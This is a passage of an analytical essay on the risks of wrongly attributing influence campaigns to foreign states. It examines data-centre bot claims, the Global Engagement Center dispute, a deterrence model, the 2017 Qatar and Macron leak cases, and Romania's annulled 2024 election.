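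O'Leary said his staff had looked into IP addresses, and promised to publish a tax filing. "This is irrefutable. This is Form 990 from the IRS," he said, according to the Utah station FOX 13. A Form 990 is a nonprofit's annual return, and the public copy normally leaves out donors' names, so it probably couldn't have proved where the money came from. O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR's reporters read the Alliance's filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Elevate, a consultancy, had posted about the project along with several other progressive groups, but its partner Gabi Finlayson said nobody paid it to make content.

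On 25 June, 45 days after that first broadcast, O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China funded the two organisations or three people he had named. Fox Business apologised on air the next day, according to a transcript in Media Matters' *Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo apologizes for guest Kevin O'Leary* (2026). A demand letter from the accused had arrived before the correction. This sequence is consistent with the cost rule, since the letter threatened to make O'Leary bear more of L himself, but it doesn't show why he changed his mind.

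In July the two organisations and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation, according to *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said he looked forward to examining the groups' funding. Fox said it had corrected the record on every programme involved. O'Leary maintains that China spreads misinformation about data centres, and the OpenAI case supports this. His error was to infer, with no evidence of a connection, that these opponents work for China.

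**Alethea's report.** On 9 July Alethea published a study of foreign activity from January to June, and *The New York Times* reported it the same day. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) sorts the activity into three layers:

- State media, with roughly 700 mentions of data centres across Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets, or about four a day.
- Covert operations, such as Storm-1516, a Russian operation that publishes invented stories on imitation news sites.
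- AI-generated material, including Facebook groups with names like "Life in Oklahoma" that people in Bangladesh run.

Alethea says the opposition is homegrown, but the layers give an impression of more foreign direction than the examples support. Both Storm-1516 stories it describes concern a data centre in Hrazdan, Armenia. Sadek says the Bangladeshi pages may exist only to make money. The state outlets are openly foreign-directed, but much of what they published came from American journalism. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, traces examples to PBS, Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal*. Alethea does not dispute this, and told Richards that foreign actors often don't fabricate, probably because they have no need to.

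Alethea also told Richards that "the analysis does not attempt to measure impact". Yet its report forecasts "material disruption to infrastructure projects" and advises organisations behind disputed projects to assume that the local conversation is already a target. Forecasting disruption requires some estimate of how many people the foreign posts reach or persuade, and 700 mentions can't provide one. Alethea's customers include organisations with reputations to protect, so it gains if a developer buys monitoring because of the forecast. That doesn't make its findings false, and Richards found nothing factually wrong with them.

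On 27 August X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. X wrote that these posts "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* describes X's screenshots, including a comic strip about electricity customers paying for data centres' subsidies. X named no accounts, and TweakTown noted that it didn't explain how it had linked the accounts to China or what the other accounts were posting.

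Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched a Clemson archive of data from suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views within days, according to *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (Stan, 2026).

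Linvill's search found only 59 of the 200 accounts, about 30%, and would have missed any that never used the hashtag. "Non-story" is therefore a fair description of what he found, but not necessarily of everything X found. The summary attached to Stan's article overstates Linvill's result by saying that "most" of the accounts had no engagement. X could settle the matter by releasing the list.

X and OpenAI also seem to have been describing the same campaign. Both showed cartoons about electricity bills and described posts on X, and both cases involve the hashtag #capacityauction. If they were, a politician who cites the June and August disclosures as two discoveries is counting one operation twice.

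X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres. Nothing in Linvill's findings suggests that X invented the accounts, and OpenAI's report makes it likely that they were Chinese. The conflict of interest concerns which accounts X picked out, since it chose one in every thousand from the bot farm, and those opposed the data centres its owner needs. A platform that found ten operations and announced only the ones that embarrassed its opponents could attribute every operation correctly and still mislead the public about who interferes in what.

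### The case that the threat is real

Chris Stewart, a former congressman who served on the House Intelligence Committee, told Deseret News (2026) that China had decided it could win the AI race by turning Americans against data centres. "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000," he said. X had not claimed that the rest of the bot farm posted about data centres, so the larger number is a guess. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania wrote that China wants America "divided, afraid to build, and dependent". John Moolenaar, a Republican House committee chairman, accepts that Americans have legitimate questions about data centres but says China is using overt state media and "more disguised methods" to divide them, according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*.

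OpenAI's account of the operators' plans is better evidence for their view. One work report the operators uploaded describes building believable Facebook personas, keeping backup accounts, mixing ordinary posts with paid advertising, and avoiding signs of coordination that Facebook might detect. People who write such plans probably intend to try again. The lack of an audience in January is also weak evidence that the operators were harmless, because Linvill thinks X suspended the accounts before they could gather followers. The results would be different if platforms stopped looking for such campaigns.

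Linvill also told NPR that he couldn't rule out China quietly paying influencers. A search for fake accounts wouldn't find such payments, since the influencers would be real people. He added that China had little need to pay anybody, because people who talk about data centres have their own opinions.

This evidence doesn't make China a good explanation for the backlash. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, opposition to building a data centre nearby rose by 12 percentage points between February–March and early August, to 61%. The 90 posts came before that rise and had almost no readers. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the wider evidence three weeks before X's announcement and found mostly ineffective bot farms, critical state media coverage, and a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party who funds small activist groups.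 Masley accepts that these groups have blocked a project in one or two places. Even there, activists who take the billionaire's money are following a state's orders only if the state directs the billionaire.

Stewart himself warned developers not to tell a community that China had duped it, because "some of their concerns are real", but members of Congress kept asking for investigations. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI and White House advisers in June, and Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department a few days later. In September, two House chairmen urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). On 3 December, Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese links to a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann, 2026,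 *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*). An investigation with the power to demand bank records could find evidence that a hashtag search cannot. A request for an investigation is not evidence, but it may affect the accused in much the same way.

### Who can still check

Linvill's check depended on a hashtag that happened to be legible in a screenshot, and on his university's own archive. A few years earlier, he could have expected a dataset from the platform. From 2017, Facebook and Twitter, and sometimes YouTube, reported on the networks they removed and sometimes released the accounts' data. The FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force that autumn, and Congress established a Foreign Malign Influence Center in the office of the director of national intelligence in December 2019. Lawfare points out that all of this happened while Donald Trump was president.

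The Stanford Internet Observatory was one of the main users of the platforms' data. From 2019 to 2024 it published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations, covering governments, political parties, public relations firms and mercenaries. Its researchers could follow an operation across several platforms, whereas each company saw only its own. Their findings did not always support the platform's description of an operation.

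On 26 October 2022, Twitter released datasets on six networks to a group of approved researchers. Its staff had tied three of the networks to China and three to Iran, and all six had targeted the American midterm elections. Stanford and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis on 1 November. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. Publishing these figures gave readers an accurate sense of the operations' size without anyone having to deny that they were foreign.

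Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after that release. DiResta calls the August 2026 announcement X's first public takedown in years, but X released no data with it. Other data has also become harder for researchers to get. According to Tech Policy Press, Twitter's free data access supported more than 17,500 academic papers between 2020 and 2023, and the equivalent can now cost more than $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow viral posts on its platforms.

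The Observatory shrank in June 2024. Michigan Public (2024) cites a *Washington Post* report that the Observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, posted "Free speech wins again!" Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory and said that work on child safety and other online harms would continue under new leadership. DiResta, the Observatory's former research manager, describes it as shut down. Both accounts could be true if the Observatory kept its name but stopped its work on foreign operations. Nothing on the scale of the 70 analyses has replaced that work.

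Investigations and lawsuits can raise the penalty for publishing attributions without making the labels any more accurate. Stanford spent a seven-figure sum responding to those over its election research, and would have spent that money even if every finding had been right. Some universities will conclude that it is safer not to investigate influence operations.

### The Global Engagement Center

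The US government also lost its main office for exposing foreign propaganda, the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC), which was responsible for countering such propaganda and disinformation abroad. Its opponents came to believe it censored Americans. Congress ended the GEC, and in mid-April 2025 the department closed its successor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the office had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". The Defense Department had already cancelled the Minerva Initiative, which funded academic research on security (Greene, 2025, *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research*).

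Shellenberger (2023), a journalist, made the charge earlier, telling a House subcommittee that a "Censorship Industrial Complex" of government agencies, contractors and technology platforms had conspired to censor people for disfavoured views. On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, published documents that she said proved the GEC's part in it. They concern the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of four research organisations, including Stanford's, that tracked rumours about the 2020 election. Rogers argues that the GEC could not legally target Americans' speech and so outsourced the job to the partnership, which asked platforms to remove posts.

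Rogers's main example is a tip numbered EIP-556, in which a GEC analyst sent the partnership some tweets about leaked video calls between left-wing activists and federal employees. Edited clips of the calls had gone viral with the claim that the participants were planning a coup. Rogers says the analyst "egregiously violated" the GEC's foreign remit because the speech was domestic.

DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, replies as a party to the dispute. She helped run the partnership, and Congress subpoenaed her and her colleagues. She makes these points:

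- The partnership handled 639 relevant tickets, and its own analysts created most of them. The GEC submitted only 15 tips, and none asked anyone to censor anything.
- Thirteen of the 15 named a specific foreign state outlet or proxy, such as RT or Sputnik.
- The partnership's analysts raised nine of the 15 with technology companies and ignored the other six.
- Across all the links that the partnership reported to platforms, from any source, the platforms took no visible action on 65%, labelled 21%, removed 13% and partly blocked 1%.
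- Rogers cites 475,581 tweets about the video calls. That is the partnership's count, made after the election, of how far the story had spread.

Jordan's committee published the tips in November 2023, so others can check DiResta's counts, which deserve more weight than either side's account of the other's motives. The counts are very hard to reconcile with a scheme to suppress millions of posts, and the courts have not found such a scheme either. A federal appeals court saw "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship, and a court dismissed a separate suit against the partnership's researchers in the summer of 2026. The Trump administration changed sides and settled another case, against the State Department, so that case ended without a ruling on the facts.

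Part of the criticism still holds, because a government office can influence a platform or a research group without demanding anything. The analyst behind EIP-556 wrote that potential links to Americans prevented further investigation, but sent the tweets anyway because such content was "ripe for foreign proxy media amplification". Nearly any divisive American post would meet that test. Three days later the analyst did report Sputnik amplifying the claims, which supports the prediction but doesn't make the original speakers foreign. An office that can only act on foreign propaganda always has a reason to look for a foreign connection. A rule against passing on Americans' posts until a foreign account had shared them would have removed that incentive.

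The partnership had a similar incentive and resisted it. Stanford's researchers founded it expecting foreign actors to try to discredit the 2020 election, but they reported that most of the false stories came from the sitting president and his inner circle. Blaming Russia would have been much safer than publishing that finding, which made them powerful domestic enemies.

Rogers praised X's August announcement as a shift towards exposing propaganda. DiResta replied that Stanford and the old Twitter had already done that and released the data. On 26 August, the day before X's statement, a State Department contractor had advertised for an analyst to investigate foreign influence campaigns, map bot networks and work with universities.

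## Diplomatic escalation after a wrong attribution

When a government blames the wrong state for an influence operation, the accused state can answer back. Pamment and Smith list denunciations, diplomatic measures and "strikebacks" among the possible results of a government's attribution. A typical path from an alert to such a response looks like this:

| Step | What it takes to undo a mistake |
|---|---|
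| Analysts turn an alert into an internal assessment | Correcting a file |
| Officials complain privately to the other state's ambassador | A private apology |
| A minister names the state in public | A public retraction, after allies and newspapers have repeated the claim |
| The government imposes sanctions or expels diplomats | Lifting the measures, and persuading the other state to lift its own |
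| The government suspends a treaty obligation as a countermeasure | Resuming the obligation, and possibly paying compensation |

An error first becomes hard to reverse when a minister names the state in public. Until then, changing course embarrasses only a few officials. According to *Calling Out Russia* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025), French security officials long worried that naming a state pushes a government from dialogue towards forceful responses, and they thought private warnings worked better. Once the accuser has expelled diplomats, it can no longer undo the damage alone, because the other state has probably expelled some too.

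Governments can also skip steps in escalation. In 1998 the US Defense Department found that somebody was taking sensitive data from military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. The United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, and investigators first blamed Iraq. The US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. This was a network intrusion, not an influence operation, but the investigators erred by settling on the enemy they already had in mind.

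### State responsibility and countermeasures

Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations (Article 2). Posts by a military intelligence unit count as the state's own conduct because the unit is a state organ (Article 4). A contractor's posts count if the state instructed, directed or controlled the work (Article 8). Volunteers' posts normally count only if the state later acknowledges and adopts them as its own (Article 11).

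A breach of international law is often harder to establish than attribution. Smith and colleagues define foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour. An accuser could therefore prove who ran a set of fake accounts and still have no legal right to take countermeasures.

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state takes to make another state stop a wrongful act or repair the harm. Under the International Law Commission's (2001) commentary on its articles on state responsibility, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrongful act. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first demand that the other state comply, and must offer to negotiate. These two steps give a wrongly accused government a chance to show that it was not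 involved.

The International Law Commission says that a state acting on its own assessment "does so at its own risk". Suppose a government suspends a neighbour's fishing rights under a treaty because it believes the neighbour ran an operation against its election. If another state ran the operation, the government has broken the treaty and has no defence. The commission does not accept an honest but unjustified belief in a breach as an excuse.

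These rules do not cover retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation, such as restricting diplomatic contacts, withdrawing voluntary aid and imposing some embargoes. A government can also expel a diplomat without giving a reason. The law therefore puts the risk of error on the accuser only at the last step in the table. It does little to discourage a mistaken statement or expulsion, although these are much more likely responses to a network of fake accounts.

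### Qatar's news agency, 2017

The two best-documented disputes from 2017 show how governments respond diplomatically to doubtful attributions, but neither began with an automated detection. The closest cases involving automated data are Israel's accusation against Motasem Dalloul and the claims about the Yandex strikes, and neither is known to have led to sanctions or expulsions.

On 24 May 2017, Qatari government and news websites quoted the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, praising Iran and the Palestinian group Hamas, according to WGBH's *United Arab Emirates Hacked Qatar, Sparking Gulf Crisis* (2017). Qatar said hackers had planted the story. Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* reports that witnesses confirmed the emir had given no speech at the military ceremony where he supposedly spoke, though he had attended it. Saudi and Emirati media insisted that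 the quotations were real.

On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar. Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border, and the Emirates told Qatari citizens to leave, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why The Hell Everyone Is Talking About Qatar Lately* (2017).

Two competing attributions of the hack followed. On 6 June CNN reported that US investigators believed Russian hackers were responsible, and Snopes' *Qatar Fake News Crisis* (2017) notes that the FBI had sent a team to Doha. On 16 July *The Washington Post* cited unnamed US intelligence officials who said the Emirates had orchestrated the hack, though it was unclear whether they had carried it out themselves or hired someone. The Emirati minister Anwar Gargash and the country's ambassador in Washington both denied this, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017).

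Both reports could be true, because Russian criminals could have worked for an Emirati client. In that case, anyone who took "Russian hackers" in June to mean the Russian government would have accused the wrong state. If the July report was right, the UAE had planted the evidence against Qatar and was also one of the states punishing it.

Qatar's interior ministry announced in June that investigators, with help from the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency, had confirmed the hack. The blockade still lasted until January 2021. The fake story was only one of its causes. Saudi Arabia also accused Qatar of backing the Houthi rebels in Yemen, and Al-Bab calls the story an "excuse". Proving the quotations false did not address these older grievances, so it gave the four governments little reason to back down.

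### The Macron leaks

On 5 May 2017, hours before the legal blackout on campaigning began, hackers published emails stolen from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign. Some of the documents were fakes or had false material added. France responded without naming a culprit. Trend Micro had already attributed a phishing attack on the campaign to APT28, the group it had only tentatively linked to the attack on TV5Monde. A second company, ThreatConnect, found similarities to APT28's methods but could not confirm the attribution.

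On 1 June Guillaume Poupard, head of France's cybersecurity agency, said his investigators had found no trace of APT28 in the hack, which was so simple that "it could have been practically anyone". In the interview, reported in CBS News' *French security chief warns of risk for "permanent war" in cyberspace*, he also said that some past attacks on France had strangely resembled Chinese ones but had not come from China. He warned that accusing the wrong country would bring "international chaos". The head of the US National Security Agency had sounded surer on 9 May, when he told the Senate that his staff had watched the Russians penetrate French infrastructure and had warned France.

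*The Macron Leaks Operation*, a 2019 study from the Atlantic Council and the French military research institute IRSEM, treats the affair as three separate acts: a disinformation campaign, a hack and a leak. Each seems to have involved different people. *Le Monde* concluded that members of English-speaking neo-Nazi circles had probably published forged documents about an offshore account two days before the leak. American far-right activists launched the hashtag #MacronLeaks. Researchers examined 23,036 accounts that joined the hashtag's conversation and thought only 1.5% might be active supporters of Russian information activities, though those accounts posted about twice as much as the others.

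The data scientist Emilio Ferrara used automated analysis to identify nearly 18,000 bot accounts in the "#MacronLeaks" conversation, many of which had supported the American far right in 2016. The bots are evidence about who spread the documents, not about who stole them. An official who had blamed Russia for the leak that weekend because of a bot count would have treated the work of several groups as one Russian operation.

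France made its own accusation on 29 April 2025, when its Foreign Ministry said that the GRU had used APT28 in "attempts to destabilize the French elections in 2017". The statement does not specify the leak, the forged documents or the hashtag, so it is narrower than a claim that Russia ran the whole affair. The Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference* describes it as the first French statement of its kind and lists Macron's campaign among the targets.

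Doubts about the evidence, such as Poupard's, cannot fully explain the eight-year delay. According to Jalabert and colleagues, the cybersecurity agency privately briefed Macron in 2017 about a Russian hack-and-leak operation, and the United States publicly blamed the GRU in 2020. They argue that France had less to lose diplomatically by naming Russia as relations with Moscow worsened. A government's refusal to name a state is therefore weak evidence that it has no suspect.

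### Does holding back invite more attacks?

Baliga and colleagues analyse this problem with a mathematical model. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the same reasoning applies to covert influence. The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then receives a noisy signal and decides whether to retaliate. The signal may miss an attack, point to the wrong attacker or be a false alarm.

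An attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. The defender therefore retaliates only against a suspect whose probability of guilt is above 1 − y. This is the earlier rule for publishing a label, p > L ÷ (L + M), with L = 1 − y and M = y.

The probability that a suspect is guilty depends on how often each suspect attacks as well as on the forensic evidence. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspicious, so they expect less retaliation and attack more too.

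The paper's example has Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. In each round there is an equal chance that Israel can attack, that Saudi Arabia can attack, or that nobody can. An attack is worth 1 to Israel 80% of the time and 0.5 otherwise. To Saudi Arabia it is worth 1 half the time and 0.25 otherwise. Iran's y is 0.25, so it retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. The table gives the probability of each signal:

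| What Iran sees | After a Saudi attack | After an Israeli attack | After an Israeli attack, with better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Signs pointing to Israel | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

At first, each country attacks only when the attack is worth 1 to it. Signs pointing to Israel then come from Israel with a weight of 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 and from Saudi Arabia with a weight of 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17. Israel is therefore 76% likely to be guilty when signs point to it, so Iran retaliates. Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia can only come from a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates after those too. Israel thus faces retaliation for two-thirds of its attacks and Saudi Arabia for one-third, which is enough to deter both when the attack is worth less.

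Now suppose that an attack is always worth 1 to Saudi Arabia, so it attacks at every opportunity. Saudi attacks that leave signs pointing to Israel become twice as likely, so the probability that Israel is guilty when those signs appear falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after those signs, and Israel starts attacking at every opportunity too, even though Israel's motives and Iran's evidence are unchanged.

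Better detection can do similar harm. In the last column Iran catches every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. These are the steps that follow, starting from the original behaviour:

1. Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia now come from Israel 62% of the time, so Iran is not sure enough of either country and stops retaliating after them.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
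3. Israel's probability of guilt after signs pointing to Israel falls to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating after those too.
4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

The chance of an attack in any round rises from 43% to 67%. If all the newly detected attacks had carried signs pointing to Israel, those signs would have made Iran 83% sure that Israel was responsible. Iran would then have been certain to retaliate, which would have cancelled out even the larger gain to Israel.

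Tian and Rizoiu's models of posting schedules would pose this danger if a government used them to guess at sponsors, because they found operations from many countries but often could not tell one country's from another's. Better detection always helps deterrence, though, if newly detected attacks are as likely as others to be traced to the right attacker. In that case, the defender's confidence after an alert depends on the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, the R ÷ F of the base-rate calculations. Reducing false alarms always helps deterrence too.

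Stronger evidence can also weaken deterrence by making ordinary evidence look inadequate. In another of the paper's examples, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. Apparent attacks without the code now look more like false alarms, so the United States retaliates after 33% of them, down from 67% before the discovery. North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

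*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a policy essay, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. The model behind the essay has an important limit as a guide to diplomacy, because the game ends when the defender moves. An innocent country that suffers retaliation cannot retaliate in turn, so the model treats a mistake as a fixed loss and cannot show a dispute escalating.

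### The case for naming states quickly

In 2022 operatives from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, planted corpses near a military base in Mali to frame French troops. France used intelligence to expose them, according to Jalabert and colleagues. If France had waited for proof that would satisfy a court, the false accusation against its soldiers would have had more time to spread. Exposure can also force operators to change their methods. In the model, every attacker attacks less when the defender becomes more willing to retaliate, which supports a general willingness to respond.

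The evidence that naming a state works as a deterrent is much weaker. Jalabert and colleagues note academic research suggesting that public attribution of cyberattacks has failed to deter attackers. Edwards (2017) points out that governments that rely on deterrence also have a reason to exaggerate how well they can identify attackers. A minister who expresses doubt weakens the threat, so a government may present a judgement held with 70% confidence as a certainty.

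Escalation seems to be rare, which is the strongest argument against worrying about it. The takedown database that Pamment and Smith used had 520 entries, about two-thirds of them with a clear attribution, and it is hard to name one that led to anything like the blockade of Qatar. Most responses to influence operations go no further than a statement, and governments have many reasons to avoid a serious dispute over fake accounts.

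Even a small risk of a serious dispute can add up over many accusations. A government that publicly names a state 20 times a year and is right 82% of the time, the figure in the illustrative Doppelgänger calculation, would make about 36 wrong accusations in ten years. If each had a 1% chance of causing a serious dispute, the chance of at least one such dispute would be about 30%. Nobody knows the real rate, and it is probably higher when the two states are already close to conflict, as the United States and Iraq were in 1998.

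Governments can lower that risk without staying silent by claiming only what they know. Smith and colleagues distinguish between attributing an operation to people based in a country, to individuals associated with an organisation, and to an organisation acting on the state's behalf. The first, least specific kind is enough to justify asking the other government to help stop the operators, and an innocent government could agree without admitting anything. Sanctions on the state require evidence that it was behind the operation.

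## Effects on domestic speech and elections

A wrongly accused government can answer through its ambassadors. A wrongly accused citizen has far fewer ways to respond, and the label can do harm in several ways:

| What happens | Who decides | What they have to show first |
|---|---|---|
| People dismiss an argument as foreign | Anyone | Nothing |
| Fewer people see the posts | A platform | Nothing, and the user may never notice |
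| The account disappears | A platform | A breach of its own rules, as it judges them |
| Platforms must block the account | Officials, or in some countries a judge | A ground in national law, often in a secret file |
| Banks freeze the person's money | Ministers who impose sanctions | Written reasons, which a court can review later |
| The person stands trial | Prosecutors and a court | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, to convict |

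More harmful consequences do not always require stronger proof. Somebody charged with a minor campaign offence gets a trial, while a person under sanctions can lose the use of a bank account without one. Speakers can be dismissed without any evidence, as happened to Motasem Dalloul and to the Utah groups that opposed a data centre. Labelling a whole campaign as state-backed can also make people lose their votes when nobody has accused them of anything.

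### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist sympathetic to Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. A network of Telegram channels had helped him reach 1.4 billion views on TikTok, according to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024).

On 28 November, Romania's defence council reported cyberattacks meant to influence the vote. It also complained that TikTok had favoured one candidate by not marking him as a politician, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian authorities reveal massive financing for pro-Russian presidential candidate Calin Georgescu*. On 2 December, the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified five files on the campaign. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting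 in the runoff, the court annulled the election. Washington Examiner's *Romania makes history overturning election due to allegations of foreign interference online* calls Romania the first country to overturn a result over alleged foreign meddling through social media.

One of the files described 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 but had been largely dormant until those two weeks, according to *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*. A Telegram channel seemed to coordinate the accounts' posts. The files also covered about 130 accounts whose owners, many of them well-known influencers, described an ideal president under the hashtag #echilibrușiverticalitate ("balance and verticality"). Most of these videos were not labelled as paid advertising.

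This is good evidence of organised promotion but weak evidence of who paid for it. Commercial sellers of fake engagement keep old, dormant accounts in stock, and the client could be a Russian agency, a Romanian businessman or a rival party.

### Who paid

A rival party did pay for one part of it. In December 2024 the investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party (PNL), which had its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, had commissioned the influencer campaign. Snoop.ro's source worked at the tax authority, which had investigated the spending. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) explains that an agency called Kensington Communication picked some 130 influencers and gave them a script about the qualities of a future president. Some influencers then wrote "Calin Georgescu" in the comments.

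Kensington denies promoting Georgescu and announced a criminal complaint over the possible diversion of its campaign. According to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, Kensington says it chose the hashtag #balanceandsincerity and somebody changed it to the "verticality" version on FameUp, the platform that ran the campaign. Who changed the hashtag, and whether they meant to help Georgescu, matters more than who paid for the original campaign.

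Some people went too far in treating the Snoop.ro story as the end of the Russian theory. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority staff, states that another Romanian party had funded the alleged Russian campaign. The PNL's money explains the 130 influencers, whose videos drew 2.4 million views, less than 0.2% of the 1.4 billion that DFRLab counted for Georgescu. It does not explain the 25,000 accounts, the Telegram channels, or the more than €1 million that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian IT expert, gave to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu.

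### What TikTok found

In a letter of 27 November, TikTok (2024) wrote that it had found no covert operation around the election and no foreign influence. By 6 December, however, it had disclosed a network of 78 accounts, run from Romania, that promoted Georgescu and had 1,781 followers in total. On 7 December it told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with his campaign.

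Ten days later TikTok announced that it had removed 4,453 accounts operating from Turkey. By 7 January it had banned 27,217 accounts from that network in all. TikTok (2024) reported in a running update that the accounts mainly promoted AUR, a nationalist opposition party, and to a smaller extent Georgescu. They posted comments instead of videos and averaged about three followers each. Somebody had paid a vendor of fake engagement to post the comments, but TikTok did not know that person's identity or location.

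Nobody has shown that the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence file are the same as the 27,217 in TikTok's network, so the second total does not confirm the first, though they are close. The file described accounts supporting Georgescu, while TikTok's network mostly supported AUR.

The House Judiciary Committee cites the letter of 7 December to cast doubt on Russian interference, and reports that TikTok's investigators consistently assessed that Russia had not run a coordinated operation for Georgescu. The letter predates TikTok's announcement of the Turkish network, so it cannot show that no large fake network existed. The investigators' assessment deserves more weight because they could see login data. But they could not see payments made outside the platform, and TikTok had an interest in the answer because the Commission was questioning the company about its own failures.

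Put side by side, the public findings look like this:

| Activity | Who reported it | Connection to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 11 accounts aimed at Romanians and Moldovans | TikTok | Believed to be linked to Sputnik |
| 78 accounts promoting Georgescu | TikTok | None reported; run from Romania |
| 27,217 accounts promoting AUR and, less often, Georgescu | TikTok | None reported; client unknown |
| About 130 influencers | Snoop.ro, from a tax authority source | None reported; the PNL paid |
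| More than €1 million for TikTok users | Snoop.ro | None reported; Peșchir paid |
| 25,000 accounts coordinated on Telegram | Romanian intelligence | Alluded to, not shown publicly |

The only row with a reported Russian connection concerns 11 accounts, which TikTok did not link to Georgescu's rise. Šlerka (May 2025) wrote in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* that Georgescu's main supporter had been formally accused of buying votes, but that nobody had been able to prove the Russian influence the intelligence service had alluded to. Russia may still have had a hand in the campaign, since a state that wanted to help Georgescu cheaply could have used this kind of vendor. The most useful fact still missing is who the vendor's client was.

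### What the court decided

The court did not need to know who the client was to annul the vote. On 27 November 2026 Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election, told reporters in Brussels that Russian influence was not the reason for the annulment. Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, reports that he attributed it to undeclared campaign spending.

Within hours, Nicușor Dan clarified his statement about Russia's role in the annulment of the elections. *Nicușor Dan revine și clarifică declarația privind rolul Rusiei la anularea alegerilor* (Cistelican, 2026) reproduces the clarification, in which Dan says that the court's reasoning does not refer to Russian influence. One of the court's three grounds was the non-transparent use of digital technology by a state or non-state operator, and the annulment did not depend on which of the two it was. Dan added that Russia had nonetheless tried to manipulate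 the vote and that a report the Prosecutor General presented in 2025 proves Russian influence.

Many people had understood the ruling differently. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, for example, says the court cited interference by "state actors", which other Romanian authorities identified as Russia.

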